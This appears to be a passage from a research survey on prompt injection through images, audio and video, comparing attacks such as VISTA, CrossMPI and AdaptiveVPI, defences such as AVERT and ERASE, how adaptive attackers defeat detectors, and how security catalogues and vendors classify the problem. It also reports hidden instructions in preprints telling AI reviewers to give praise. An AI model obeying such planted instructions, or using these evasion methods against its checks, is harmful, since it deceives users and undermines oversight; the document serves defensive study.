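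VISTA is instead meant to make a model describe a target picture rather than the one it is given. In one example, the model described a scene with a bird as a rusty metal object half under water. The attacker first covers parts of the photo in turn and asks an openly available model, Qwen3-VL, to describe what is left. The attacker allots more of the permitted change to the areas that affect the description most, then alters the photo so that the eight open encoders produce output closer to that for the target picture. No pixel value may change by more than 16 levels out of 255.

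VISTA succeeded in 93% of cases on GPT-5, 81% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when it used Qwen3-VL and sent no queries to the commercial models. Using the target model instead of Qwen3-VL took 121 queries per picture and raised the rates to 97%, 85% and 70%. VISTA therefore depends far less on queries to the target than Repeat-After-Me does.

VISTA's attacker doesn't need the user's exact words either. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tried four ways of asking what a picture showed, and the attack's success rate on each model varied by at most three percentage points. The test doesn't cover users who ask for something other than a description.

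The attack's success depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. With half the limit, VISTA with queries still reached 82% on GPT-5, but only 46% on Gemini and no more than 5% on Claude. With a quarter of the limit, the rates were 26%, 11% and 1%.

### Does the target explain the gap?

The studies can all be right, because they ask for very different things.

| Point | Perturbations in *Repeat-After-Me* | CrossMPI | VISTA without queries |
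|---|---|---|---|
| What the reply must contain | An exact tool call | The answer to the attacker's question, such as "sheep" | A description that resembles the target picture |
| What the user asks | A specific question about a document | A known question on another subject | What the picture shows |
| Models attacked | Three commercial, three open | Six open | Three commercial |
| Success rate | 0% to 10% | 66% on average | 64% to 93% |

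An older kind of image model, a classifier, may have 1,000 possible labels. An attacker who wants a particular label has to push the picture towards one of those 1,000. A language model might choose each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, so the number of possible replies of 20 tokens is

$$100{,}000^{20} = 10^{100}.$$

Chen and colleagues offer a general version of this count as a possible reason why perturbations transfer between classifiers but don't transfer when the attacker wants an exact reply. The count exaggerates the difficulty, because almost all of the possible replies are nonsense and a model doesn't pick among them at random.

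If an altered picture makes the model 99% likely to choose each of the attacker's 20 tokens once the earlier ones are in place, the whole reply has a probability of $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. At 90% per token, the probability falls to 12%, and at 50% to about one in a million. A perturbation that loses some strength on a new model may therefore still change the subject of a description, which the model can word in many ways, but almost never produce an exact tool call.

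VISTA's results show how much the definition of success matters. A language model scored how similar the reply was to a description of the target picture, and a score of 0.3 or more counted as success. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also calculated success rates at stricter thresholds for the version of VISTA that queries the target.

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
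|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

The lenient limit is reasonable for VISTA's purpose. Three people judged 300 replies from the version without queries and accepted 78% of them, close to the automatic score's 79%. But even the strictest limit allows many different wordings, whereas one wrong character can make a tool call fail.

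Results for two of the methods that Chen and colleagues tested also suggest that the target is the main difficulty. CoTTA, like VISTA, moves the encoding of one picture towards that of another. CoTTA's target is a picture of a written instruction, and it produced the right tool call at most 10% of the time. Shayegani and colleagues had also found that commands were much harder to convey this way than subjects.

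Both *Repeat-After-Me* and the CrossMPI paper test the other method, ARE. In *Repeat-After-Me*, it never produced an exact tool call, even with no limit on the change to the picture. In the CrossMPI tests, where the model had to name an animal or an object, the black-box version of ARE had some success. Its average success rate is 12% in the main table but 35% in the text, a figure that matches a different table in the appendix.

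Success rates also depend on which model is attacked. M-Attack, an earlier method that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used for comparison, succeeded 96% of the time on GPT-5 but 9% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, under the same definition of success. In the CrossMPI tests, written instructions averaged under 2% and perturbations did far better, but on the commercial models in *Repeat-After-Me*, written instructions did better than perturbations. This may be partly because most of CrossMPI's targets are older, smaller models, and Zhu had found that only the larger models obeyed instructions written in a picture.

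The explanation isn't fully proven, because no study changed only the target. VISTA and Repeat-After-Me have no commercial model in common. VISTA's user also asks about what the attack alters, so nothing competes with the attack. A more direct test would send VISTA's pictures to an agent with tools and count both the false descriptions and the wrong actions that follow from them. A false description can be enough to cause a harmful action. For example, if an agent approves refunds based on photos of damaged goods, an attacker only has to make it describe the goods as damaged.

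### What remains of the white-box assumption

An attacker can make a closed chatbot misidentify what a picture shows without having the model's weights. The attacker can also give it an instruction in visible text without them, but may need hundreds of queries and a user who overlooks the text. The attack that Bagdasaryan and colleagues described in 2023, in which a picture with no readable text makes the model write a chosen message, still seems to require the weights or something very close to them. This includes making the model write a phishing link, which must be exact because one wrong letter sends the user to a different address.

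A closed service can lose this protection if it runs on a model with published weights, or on a near copy of one. AudioHijack's results against commercial voice agents show how much an attacker can do with downloaded weights. Users usually can't tell which model a service runs on, but an attacker needs only a good guess and can test it by sending a few files.

The assumption that the attacker has a copy of the model holds for open-weight chatbots, since anyone can download the model and test attacks in private as often as they like. CrossMPI's images succeeded 99% of the time on the models they were built on, when the attacker knew the user's question. If a company trains an open model further or resizes images differently, the attacker's copy matches the deployed chatbot less closely. Attacks have failed to transfer between models in the same family, but those failures don't show how much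 change is enough to stop an attack.

Even an attacker with the model's full weights has to allow for the user's question. The pictures that Zhang and colleagues prepared for a range of questions got the attacker's link into less than a third of the answers. Uncertainty about the question protects users less when their questions are predictable. Someone who sends a chatbot a strange picture may well just ask what it is, and most of these attacks work best on that question.

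## Which defences address which assumptions?

An attack through an image or recording succeeds only if the attacker's content reaches the model intact, the model acts on it, and the result does some harm. A defence usually blocks only one of these steps.

| Defence | Assumption it removes | What an attacker can still rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out the words in a picture and filtering them | Nobody checks text inside media | A file can steer a model without words, or with words that look innocent |
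| Altering or re-encoding the file | The attacker's change reaches the model intact | Large letters survive, and so may a change designed for the alteration |
| Training the model to treat media as data | The model obeys words wherever they appear | Some attacks look unlike those in the training |
| Limiting tools or asking for confirmation | A fooled model can act | The user may believe a false answer or approve a harmful action |
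| Telling people to avoid strangers' files | The victim will hand over the file | Friends forward files, and software fetches them |

### Reading out the words

Optical character recognition (OCR) addresses visible-text injection by extracting text that a filter can check. Chen and colleagues, who built Repeat-After-Me, tried this on images they had already made to force tool calls from commercial models. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, extracted the words, and the main model received them with the image. The table gives the attack success rate against each OCR defence and four other simple defences.

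| Defence | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 47 | 85 |
| Extracted text, with any detected injection removed | 38 | 19 | 46 |
| The same, plus a warning about instructions in the image | 32 | 3 | 16 |
| All the extracted text, labelled as untrusted | 21 | 6 | 5 |
| Saving the picture as a low-quality JPEG | 21 | 24 | 65 |
| Halving the resolution and enlarging again | 4 | 25 | 57 |
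| Telling the model to treat the image as data | 36 | 11 | 14 |
| Telling the model to call only tools the user asks for | 46 | 8 | 18 |

Filtering the extracted text did little on its own, probably because the model still received the image containing the attacker's words. Labelling all the text as untrusted worked better on all three models, even though the model then received the injected words twice.

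A developer could instead withhold the picture from the model and pass on only the filtered text, much as a speech cascade passes on only a transcript. This would work for a typed letter but be useless for a holiday photo.

A filter also has to recognise an instruction as hostile. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdaptiveVPI, a benchmark whose pop-ups contain no hostile wording. They ask a web agent to do something ordinary, such as signing in again. The harm comes from the button's destination, which is specified in the page's code but doesn't appear in the screenshot.

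These pop-ups got an undefended agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to complete the harmful action about 90% of the time. Three existing detectors flagged none of the pages. Several defences had cut success to nearly zero on an older set of pop-ups, but those results depended on the pop-ups stating the harmful task openly.

### Altering the file

JPEG compression removes fine detail, including some of an adversarial perturbation. It weakened CrossMPI, the attack that makes a model answer a different question. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* also reports tests of defences that hide parts of the picture and combine the model's answers. All of these defences reduced the attack's success, but none eliminated it.

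Re-encoding an image is less effective against written instructions. Gemini 3.1 Pro still followed 65% of the attacks after the images were saved as JPEGs (see the table above). Halving the resolution nearly stopped the attacks on GPT-5.5, but blurring an image enough to make an attacker's text illegible may also make the small print on an invoice unreadable.

A more thorough method, diffusion purification, adds noise to the picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, which replaces fine detail with the model's estimate. *AVERT* (Nguyen, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four open models. On Qwen2.5-VL, it cut the average success of four kinds of perturbation attack from 88.1% to zero. But Qwen2.5-VL kept only 67.5% of its normal performance, averaged over thirteen benchmarks, with the largest losses on documents, charts and web pages, the files people most often need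 a chatbot to read accurately.

An attacker who knows about the alteration can also prepare for it. If the defender applies a transformation $T$ to every picture, the attacker includes $T$ in the calculation:

$$\min_{\delta}\; L\big(M(T(x+\delta),\,q),\; r\big)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $q$ is the question, $r$ is the reply the attacker wants, and $L$ is the penalty for missing it. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$ that works after the defender's alteration. *Cross-Modal Backdoor Attack on Connector-based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this made pictures robust to the defender's processing. That attacker had also tampered with part of the model beforehand, which a stranger sending a file can't do, but the calculation works the same way for an untouched model. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likewise describes such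 preprocessing as partial protection when attackers adapt.

AVERT, the defence that Nguyen and colleagues propose, leaves the picture alone and checks the model's answer. One of its two checks uses the fact that many attackers don't know what the user will ask and therefore prepare the same reply for every question. AVERT replaces the user's question $q$ with three unrelated ones, $q'_1$ to $q'_3$, such as a simple sum, and measures how likely the same answer $y$ remains:

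$$s = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3}\frac{1}{4}\sum_{t=1}^{4}\Big[\ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q'_j) - \ln p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x, q)\Big]$$

The inner sum covers the first four tokens of the answer. Suppose the user asks about the weather in a photo and the model gives the token "sunny" a probability of 80%. Replacing the question with an arithmetic problem might lower that probability to 0.1%, which contributes −6.7 to the sum. A token in a reply dictated by the attacker might go from 90% to 85%, which contributes −0.06. A score near zero therefore suggests that the answer has little to do with the question.

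The other check looks for patterns in the picture's activations that are unusual for clean images. It removes them and measures whether the answer becomes much less likely. If either check fails, AVERT discards the answer and generates a new one with those patterns removed. AVERT reduced average attack success to at most 0.6% on each of the four models, which kept 96% to 98.5% of their normal performance. The attackers in that test knew the model but not the defence.

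AVERT needs access to the model's activations, so a user can't add it to a commercial chatbot. Nguyen and colleagues designed it for perturbations and tested it only on them, so an attacker could still write words in the picture instead.

### Training the model to treat media as data

The simplest way to tell a model that a picture has no authority is to say so in the developer's instructions. In the Repeat-After-Me tests, this reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 14% on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but only from 47% to 36% on GPT-5.5. The model still has to apply the rule itself while processing the attack in the same sequence of tokens.

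Words in pictures may already influence models less than typed words. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) found that multimodal models are more likely to follow a hostile instruction given as text than the same words in another form, such as an image. Their defence, Pictionary, uses this difference by converting untrusted text into a picture of that text, or into sound, before the model receives it. It reduced attack success on ten models, even against adaptive attacks and human testers.

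Pictionary doesn't make strangers' pictures safe, because it relies on the defender drawing the picture from the attacker's words, whereas someone who sends a poisoned photo controls every pixel. Its protection may also not last. Zhang and colleagues attribute it to instruction training that is mostly text, and they found that harmless further training on instructions shown as images eroded it. A company could therefore weaken the protection unintentionally by training its model to follow photographed to-do lists.

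Hong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Erase the Injected Region*, train a model to ignore the injected part of a file and still use the rest. They assume an attacker who doesn't know the user's question and can change only the file. The attacker adds a strip of black text on white to one side of a picture, a clip of white text on black to a video, or a spoken passage to a recording. Anyone who looked at or listened to the whole file would notice the addition.

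The method, ERASE, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked file and writes an answer. The teacher, which never changes, receives the file with the attacker's addition blanked out, using white for pictures, silence for recordings and black frames for videos. At each step of the student's answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give to every possible next token:

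$$\ell = \sum_{v} P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

$P(v)$ is the teacher's probability for token $v$, and $Q(v)$ is the student's. Suppose the user asks what is making the noise in a recording. The teacher gives "rain" 80% and "wind" 20%, while the student gives them 10% and 5% and gives the attacker's word a higher probability. The penalty is $0.8\ln 8 + 0.2\ln 4$, or about 1.94, and training adjusts the student to reduce it. The penalty is zero when the two copies assign the same probabilities.

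The teacher can still use the rest of the file, so the student learns to answer the user's question rather than refuse. After training, nobody has to find or blank out anything.

Blanking the addition worked better than giving the teacher the original file, at least for sound. An original recording is shorter than the attacked one, so the two copies would process recordings of different lengths. Training with originals raised the model's average error rate in transcribing ordinary speech from 7.9% to 22.1%, while training with blanked recordings raised it only to 8.8%.

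Hong and colleagues tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni, an open model that accepts images, sound and video, on 1,000 items for each medium. The table gives percentages, and "Attack followed" includes replies that only partly followed the injected instruction.

| Model and medium | Correct answers: clean file, no defence | Correct answers: attacked file, no defence | Correct answers: attacked file, ERASE | Attack followed: no defence | Attack followed: ERASE |
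|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, image | 51.7 | 42.6 | 54.1 | 4.8 | 0.0 |
| 3B, audio | 60.6 | 25.9 | 60.1 | 18.4 | 0.0 |
| 3B, video | 38.0 | 20.2 | 39.4 | 29.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, image | 59.3 | 46.6 | 59.7 | 9.4 | 0.0 |
| 7B, audio | 66.6 | 32.3 | 63.4 | 12.4 | 0.0 |
| 7B, video | 38.3 | 27.4 | 39.4 | 18.7 | 0.0 |

ERASE's recovery of correct answers is more impressive than its zero attack success rates. The smaller model followed fewer than 5% of the image attacks even without a defence, so there was little to prevent. But the spoken passages more than halved its accuracy on recordings, and ERASE restored nearly all of it. An earlier defence, ARGUS, also stopped almost every audio attack on that model, but with ARGUS the model answered only 33.1% of the users' questions correctly.

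The attacks in the main test all asked for a random string of letters, so ERASE might have learned to ignore only that kind of request. Hong and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 75 varied instructions, such as changing the language of the answer. The undefended models followed 42% to 59% of these instructions in recordings, while ERASE followed at most 0.4% in any medium.

The training depends on each of these attacks occupying a separate region that can be left out of the teacher's copy. An instruction written across the face of a receipt has no such region, and neither does an AudioHijack recording, where the change runs through the sound itself. Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem of overlap but didn't test attackers who adapt to ERASE.

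### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A fixed test measures how well a defence handles attacks that weren't designed to defeat that defence. A real attacker who encounters the defence can change the attack. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) measured the difference for twelve published defences against jailbreaks and text-based prompt injection, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations.

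They chose an attack for each defence and gave it plenty of computing time. In one method, a language model repeatedly rewrote the injection and kept the best-scoring versions. In another, the attacking model learned from its successes. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 people.

| Defence against prompt injection | How it works | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
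| Spotlighting | Marks which text to trust | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Over 95% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Trains the model on examples of injection | 2% | 96% |

Filters did little better, with the adaptive attack succeeding more than 90% of the time against three of the four detectors and 71% of the time against the other. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked a lot of harmless text. On a smaller set of cases that both people and the automated search attempted, the search succeeded on 69% and the people collectively succeeded on all of them.

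Hong and colleagues also tested Meta-SecAlign, and attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time in every medium. They applied the method to a different model, and Nasr and colleagues attacked Meta-SecAlign only with text, so the 96% doesn't carry over directly. But a near-zero success rate for fixed attacks doesn't show whether a defence will hold, and ERASE's zeros also come from fixed attacks.

Even against the same kind of attack, a zero has limits. If an attack fails in 1,000 independent trials, its true success rate could still be about 0.3%, by the usual 95% standard. At that rate, someone who sent 1,000 such files would have a 95% chance of at least one success:

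$$1 - (1 - 0.003)^{1000} \approx 0.95$$

The same caution applies to any injection rate that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google gives for its own models. Repeat-After-Me succeeded far more often against Claude Opus 4.7 after a full search than on the first attempt, so a rate means little without the number of attempts. A rate that combines text and other media can also hide a weakness to one of them. If 95 text attacks all fail and five image attacks all succeed, the overall rate is 5%.

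### Defences that faced adaptive media attacks

Zhang and colleagues designed AdaptiveVPI to test defences against an attacker who knows how they work. A language model makes up to ten attempts at each page, rewriting the pop-up and changing the page's background in response to the defence's feedback, but it can't inspect the defence's weights. The table shows how often the agent completed the harmful action, such as typing into a fake login form, as a percentage of runs on the original and adapted pages.

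| Defence | Agent sees only screenshots: fixed, then adapted | Agent also gets a list of buttons and fields: fixed, then adapted |
|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard, which examines the screenshot | 24.3, then 78.3 | 15.9, then 80.6 |
| DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task | 60.9, then 88.3 | 70.4, then 74.1 |
| In-Context Defense, which shows the agent examples of caution | 36.9, then 69.8 | 90.9, then 95.2 |
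| WARD-2B, which classifies the page | 91.5, then 96.1 | 87.0, then 92.0 |

The adapted attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average against both kinds of agent. But the original pages already worked about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely affected them, so adaptation mattered mainly where a defence had seemed to work.

SnapGuard's apparent success was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check on the screenshot's visual complexity, and for one kind of agent the plain borders around the page triggered that check. An attacker could evade it by changing the background, without making the request look more legitimate.

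Pages that had succeeded against Qwen3-VL-8B also compromised agents built on two other open models 84% to 95% of the time, on average, even though the attacker hadn't queried those agents. A plausible sign-in notice evidently transfers between models far better than most perturbations do.

Zhang and colleagues then trained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. Attack success on the original fixed pages fell to zero, but the retrained detector raised false alarms on 39% of harmless pop-ups for one kind of agent and 77% for the other, compared with 1% before. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. They didn't report new adaptive attacks against the retrained detector.

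AVERT did better against attackers who knew about it, though the test covered only one model, Qwen2-VL. In one version of the test, the attacker designed pictures to keep their message after AVERT removed suspicious patterns. These succeeded 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 75% to 84% without the defence. That is still far above the 0.6% success rate against AVERT on this model when attackers didn't know about it.

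In the other version, the attacker also tried to pass both checks. Eight of 48 pictures worked on the undefended model when the attacker knew the question, and seven of those still worked with AVERT. None worked when the attacker didn't know the question, even without a defence. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that evading the checks weakens the injection. This is plausible, but they were testing their own defence with two strategies and a limited search.

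AVERT's question check may share a weakness with MELON, a similar defence for text. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. Nasr and colleagues got past it 95% of the time with injections that told the model to behave differently during the second run. The equivalent attack on AVERT's check would be a picture that changes the model's answers to only some questions.

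The result is similar for audio. The best detector tested on AudioHijack missed many more poisoned recordings when the attacker aimed for less attention, and Chen and colleagues report that its precision also fell, from 98% to 90%.

### Limiting what a fooled model can do

Other defences are meant to limit the damage when an injection succeeds. They work best when software enforces the limit. In the Repeat-After-Me tests, the attack still worked when the model was told to call the tool only if the user's request required it. If the software had given the model no tools while it answered a question about a document, no wording in the picture could have caused a real call.

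People use agents because they want them to act. An assistant that reads an invoice and schedules the payment needs both the file and the payment tool, but a developer can still restrict what the tool can do, for example by allowing payments only to suppliers already on the company's list.

Data can leak through features that don't look like tools. One of the attacks in the AVERT tests makes the model's reply include the web address of a picture, with the user's question written into the address. If the chat program loads pictures automatically, it sends the question to whoever runs the website at that address. A developer who removes the email tool but leaves automatic picture loading on hasn't prevented this leak.

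A guard such as DeAction instead checks whether each action fits the user's task. DeAction was relatively good at refusing permission requests unrelated to the task, but it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs for the agent that gets a list of buttons and fields, and in 5 of 60 for the other agent. Zhang and colleagues had replaced its usual guard model with Qwen3-VL-8B, so the original may do better. If each alarm became a request for confirmation, people would probably get used to clicking "yes".

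Asking the user to confirm an action also works only if the request shows what the action will do. A user asked whether to click "Continue" on an AdaptiveVPI pop-up would learn very little from the question. The program would have to show where the link leads, and the user would have to recognise the address as wrong.

Limits on tools do nothing about false answers, such as telling a recruiter that a weak applicant is well qualified.

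### Should people avoid files from strangers?

Advising users not to upload files from strangers targets the assumption that the victim will give the poisoned file to the chatbot. This may be reasonable advice for a funny picture that nobody needs explained, but it rules out some of the most useful things a chatbot does. Recruiters read CVs from people they have never met, accounts clerks get invoices from new suppliers, and someone with poor hearing may want a transcript of a voice message because they don't know who left it.

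The advice also doesn't cover pictures that friends forward or agents fetch, or commands that someone plays nearby. Even a familiar supplier's email account can be taken over by someone else.

People can do more by changing what they let the chatbot do with the file. A recruiter could use a chatbot without email access, and a clerk could compare the bank details in a summary with the invoice and with earlier payments. The dialog-poisoning attack of 2023 depended on a poisoned reply staying in the conversation history. Starting a new conversation after handling an outside file removes any such reply. It is also safer not to enter a password on a page reached through a chatbot's description of a picture.

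These checks work for facts that appear in the file but work poorly for judgements, such as whether an applicant seems suitable. The recruiter would have to read the whole CV to know whether the answer was fair, so the chatbot would save no time.

Employers can often do more than their staff to reduce the risk. A company that screens CVs can run the chatbot without tools, require a person to read every rejected application, and test the system with CVs it has altered. An individual using a chatbot on a phone may not know which accounts it can access.

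## Who counts this as a vulnerability, and has it been used outside research?

The main security catalogues classify a hostile instruction in a picture as prompt injection. Companies that run chatbots are less consistent, and may accept one report as a security bug but dismiss another as a trick played on the user. Their decisions affect which problems get fixed and which get counted, because a problem the company doesn't consider a vulnerability may never appear in a public vulnerability database.

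### Where a poisoned photo fits in the catalogues

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes ranked lists of software risks. One of the nine example attacks in its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* is an image that contains a hidden prompt and accompanies harmless text. OWASP doesn't specify in the example who gave the image to the model.

That omission matters because a user-carried injection fits both of the entry's main categories. OWASP defines an indirect injection as one that comes from external sources, "such as websites or files", which covers a photo the user uploaded as well as a page the software fetched. It defines a direct injection as one in which the user's own input changes the model's behaviour, even by accident, and this arguably covers someone who uploads a stranger's poisoned photo. Two analysts could therefore record the same attack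 differently, depending on whether they regard the photo as the user's input or as outside content.

The entry does treat media as a distinct problem. It warns that attackers may exploit interactions between a picture and the text beside it, and calls for research on defences designed for multimodal models. It also points out that an injection can work without being visible to people, as long as the model processes it. But it doesn't mention sound, and its seven recommended measures, such as limiting the model's access to other systems, apply to any kind of input.

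OWASP (2026) updated the list in August. According to a summary by the security company Invicti, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the prompt injection entry now covers instructions hidden in images, audio and video, as well as injections that persist in a chatbot's memory.

NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker can control. An indirect injection requires "resource control", the ability to change documents, web pages or other material that the model takes in at runtime. A direct attack requires only query access, the ability to send input to the model. A stranger who alters a photo is therefore an indirect attacker no matter who uploads it, which avoids OWASP's ambiguity. NIST doesn't distinguish a victim who uploads the photo from one whose software fetches it. It also has no separate class for media, and notes only that attacks on a model's instructions are relevant to multimodal models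 too.

The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its *Direct* prompt-injection technique covers an attacker who is the model's user, while *Indirect* covers prompts that arrive through a separate channel, such as "text or multimedia pulled from databases or websites". *Indirect* therefore explicitly includes media but groups them with text. The examples suggest content that software fetches, although the words "such as" mean that an uploaded file could also count.

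ATLAS also has a third category, for injections triggered by a user's action or some other event. According to MITRE's *Triggered*, these often target agents, and the hostile prompt may already be somewhere in the victim's environment. A poisoned picture that sits in a mailbox until the owner asks an assistant about new messages would fit well. An upload might also fit, since uploading is a user action, but the category is based on when the injection takes effect, not how the file arrived.

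| Catalogue | Separates user-carried from fetched content? | Separates media from text? |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 entry | No, and a user-carried file could count as direct or indirect | Partly, with a paragraph and an example on multimodal attacks |
| NIST, 2025 edition | No, both depend on resource control | No |
| MITRE ATLAS | No, though "Triggered" records that a user's action can set off an attack | No, "Indirect" names both |

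The catalogues also disagree about how to classify jailbreaks. Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, complained that an earlier edition of the NIST report wrongly treated jailbreaking as a kind of prompt injection. OWASP still does this. The 2025 edition of the NIST report puts jailbreaks under "direct prompting attacks" and adds misuse enablement, which means getting around a system's restrictions, as a separate attacker's goal. That makes it easier to distinguish a user who wants forbidden content from a stranger who wants to deceive the user.

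A company that plans its tests from one of these lists could easily miss user-carried media. It could test hostile web pages for "indirect" injection and typed jailbreaks for "direct" injection, and mark both as covered without ever uploading a poisoned photo.

### Is it social engineering?

Viktor Markopoulos of the security company FireTail found that Gemini followed instructions written in Unicode characters that don't appear on the screen but still reach the model. Google replied to his report in 2025 that this wasn't a security bug and that attackers could exploit it only through social engineering, according to BleepingComputer's *Google won't fix new ASCII smuggling attack in Gemini* (2025). Social engineering means manipulating a person into doing something that helps the attacker, such as revealing a password.

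The best argument for Google's position is that a chatbot without tools only displays text, like a mail program showing a phishing message. The mail program has no bug, even if the reader believes the message. Calling the chatbot's behavior a vulnerability also implies that someone can fix it, but no known fix makes a language model reliably ignore instructions in the material it reads. OWASP says it is unclear whether any foolproof prevention exists. A company that paid for every new wording or picture that fooled its model would keep receiving reports of the same underlying weakness.

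The opposing argument is that the attacker has deceived the model, not the user. A person who asks what a photo shows is using the product as advertised, hasn't ignored a warning, and may have no way to see the instruction. If the reply contains a phishing link, the link comes from a service the user chose to trust, unlike one in a stranger's email. Software companies have also long fixed flaws that need a user's help. For example, if opening a PDF lets an attacker take over a computer, the PDF reader's developer doesn't usually blame the user.

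The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate flaws from 0 to 10, supports this second view. It treats the need for a user's help as a reason to lower the score, but not to reject the flaw. In version 3.1, the part of the score that measures how easily someone can exploit a flaw is

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U.$$

$V$ depends on where the attacker must be, $C$ on how complicated the attack is, and $P$ on what access the attacker must already have. $U$ is 0.85 if no other person has to do anything and 0.62 if someone does, so requiring someone else to act reduces $E$ by 27%. For example, a flaw that lets anyone on the internet read all of a victim's data, with no special access and no other effects, scores 7.5 (high) if the victim doesn't have to do anything. It scores 6.5 (medium) if the victim must first open a file.

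CVSS suits an attack that steals data better than one that slants an answer. It measures lost confidentiality, altered data and interrupted service, and it isn't obvious how to score an attack that makes a chatbot describe a falling share price as an opportunity. The score therefore helps to show that a flaw can count as a vulnerability even when it requires user involvement, but it doesn't settle whether a false answer is a security problem.

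Google's reply is also harder to defend in the case it addressed. Markopoulos had placed the hidden characters in emails and calendar invitations, which Gemini could read from the user's account, so the victim didn't need to paste anything. BleepingComputer reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot resisted the same hidden characters, apparently because they cleaned up their input. A company can remove these characters from calendar invitations, where they serve no purpose, even though no one can yet make a model immune to persuasion.

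### What companies agree to fix

Google told The Register (*Honey, I shrunk the image and now I'm pwned*, 2025) that the image-scaling attack on the Gemini CLI wasn't a vulnerability in the tool's default configuration, because a user had to override a setting and declare the input trusted. It also said it would add a clearer warning for people who turn off the safeguard.

This argument is stronger than the one about hidden characters, since the tool would otherwise have asked before sending anything. But it doesn't settle what the user agreed to. Someone who lets an assistant use their calendar without asking each time has accepted that it may make mistakes with the calendar, but they probably haven't thought about whether it could follow instructions embedded in a holiday photo.

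Google's rules for rewarding researchers, announced in October 2025, cover attacks that change something in a victim's account or data ("rogue actions") and attacks that leak sensitive information. An indirect prompt injection that unlocks someone's door through Google Home would qualify. Google directs complaints about the content of a model's output to its ordinary feedback channels, because it doesn't think a reward programme is the right way to deal with such problems.

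This rule is practical because a researcher can prove that an attack caused an unauthorized action, and engineers can often fix the permission that allowed it. How the file arrived also matters less, since a poisoned photo that makes a chatbot send an email counts as a rogue action whether the user uploaded it or an agent fetched it. But the rule leaves most attacks on chatbots without tools in the content category. Reporting the picture that makes a chatbot praise a weak job applicant would probably earn no reward, even though the employer may act on the answer.

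I think the product is at fault when the user asks an ordinary question about a file and the answer serves whoever made the file. In social engineering, the attacker instead persuades the user to do something they would have refused to do after a clear warning. Many real attacks will combine the two, such as when a flattering email gets someone to upload a poisoned picture. The product is still at fault in these cases, just as a PDF reader is at fault for letting a document take over the computer, even if a persuasive email got the user to open it.

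### What the incident counts measure

For its 2026 list, OWASP checked its members' opinions against records of real incidents for the first time. Invicti reports that the project collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, 6,639 of them with enough detail to classify. Practitioners voted prompt injection the greatest risk, but it wouldn't have made the top ten in a ranking based only on incidents.

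It stayed first because the vote counts for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter. If $v$ is a risk's score in the vote and $d$ its score in the incident data, and both run from 0 to 1, the weighting works like this:

$$s = 0.75\,v + 0.25\,d$$

A risk with the maximum vote and no incidents would score 0.75. A risk with the highest incident score would need more than two-thirds of the maximum vote to rank above it. These scores are illustrative, since OWASP may use a different scale, but they show why first place is mainly evidence of what practitioners worry about.

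OWASP's report attributes the low count to successful defence: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, 2026). That may be partly true, but it is hard to test, because people could take a high count as proof of the danger and still credit a low one to defence. And if injection through media is mostly undefended, as Invicti describes it, defence can't explain why incidents involving images and recordings are rare.

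Vulnerability databases mostly list flaws in products, so they can also omit attacks that gave someone a false answer, especially if the vendor had already decided that false answers aren't vulnerabilities.

ATLAS records each technique's maturity. It labels a technique "realized" if real attackers have used it and "demonstrated" if someone has shown it working on a realistic system. In PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue that may be out of date, *Direct* lists direct injection as "realized" and *Indirect* lists indirect injection as only "demonstrated". These labels cover text and multimedia attacks together, so they can't show how often anyone uses either kind.

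### Hidden text in papers and CVs

People have already used indirect injection in text outside research, and some of the best-documented attempts rely on the victim to give the file to the model. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported that it had found hidden instructions in 17 preprints (papers posted before peer review) whose lead authors came from 14 institutions. The instructions, in white or very small type, told AI models to review the papers favourably. A reviewer who uploaded such a paper to a chatbot would have delivered the injection without knowing it.

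One professor involved told Nikkei that the hidden text was meant to catch "lazy reviewers" who used AI where conferences had banned it. That explanation could fit an instruction to include an odd phrase in the review, because the phrase would expose the reviewer. It fits an instruction to give only praise less well, because the author benefits when nobody notices the instruction.

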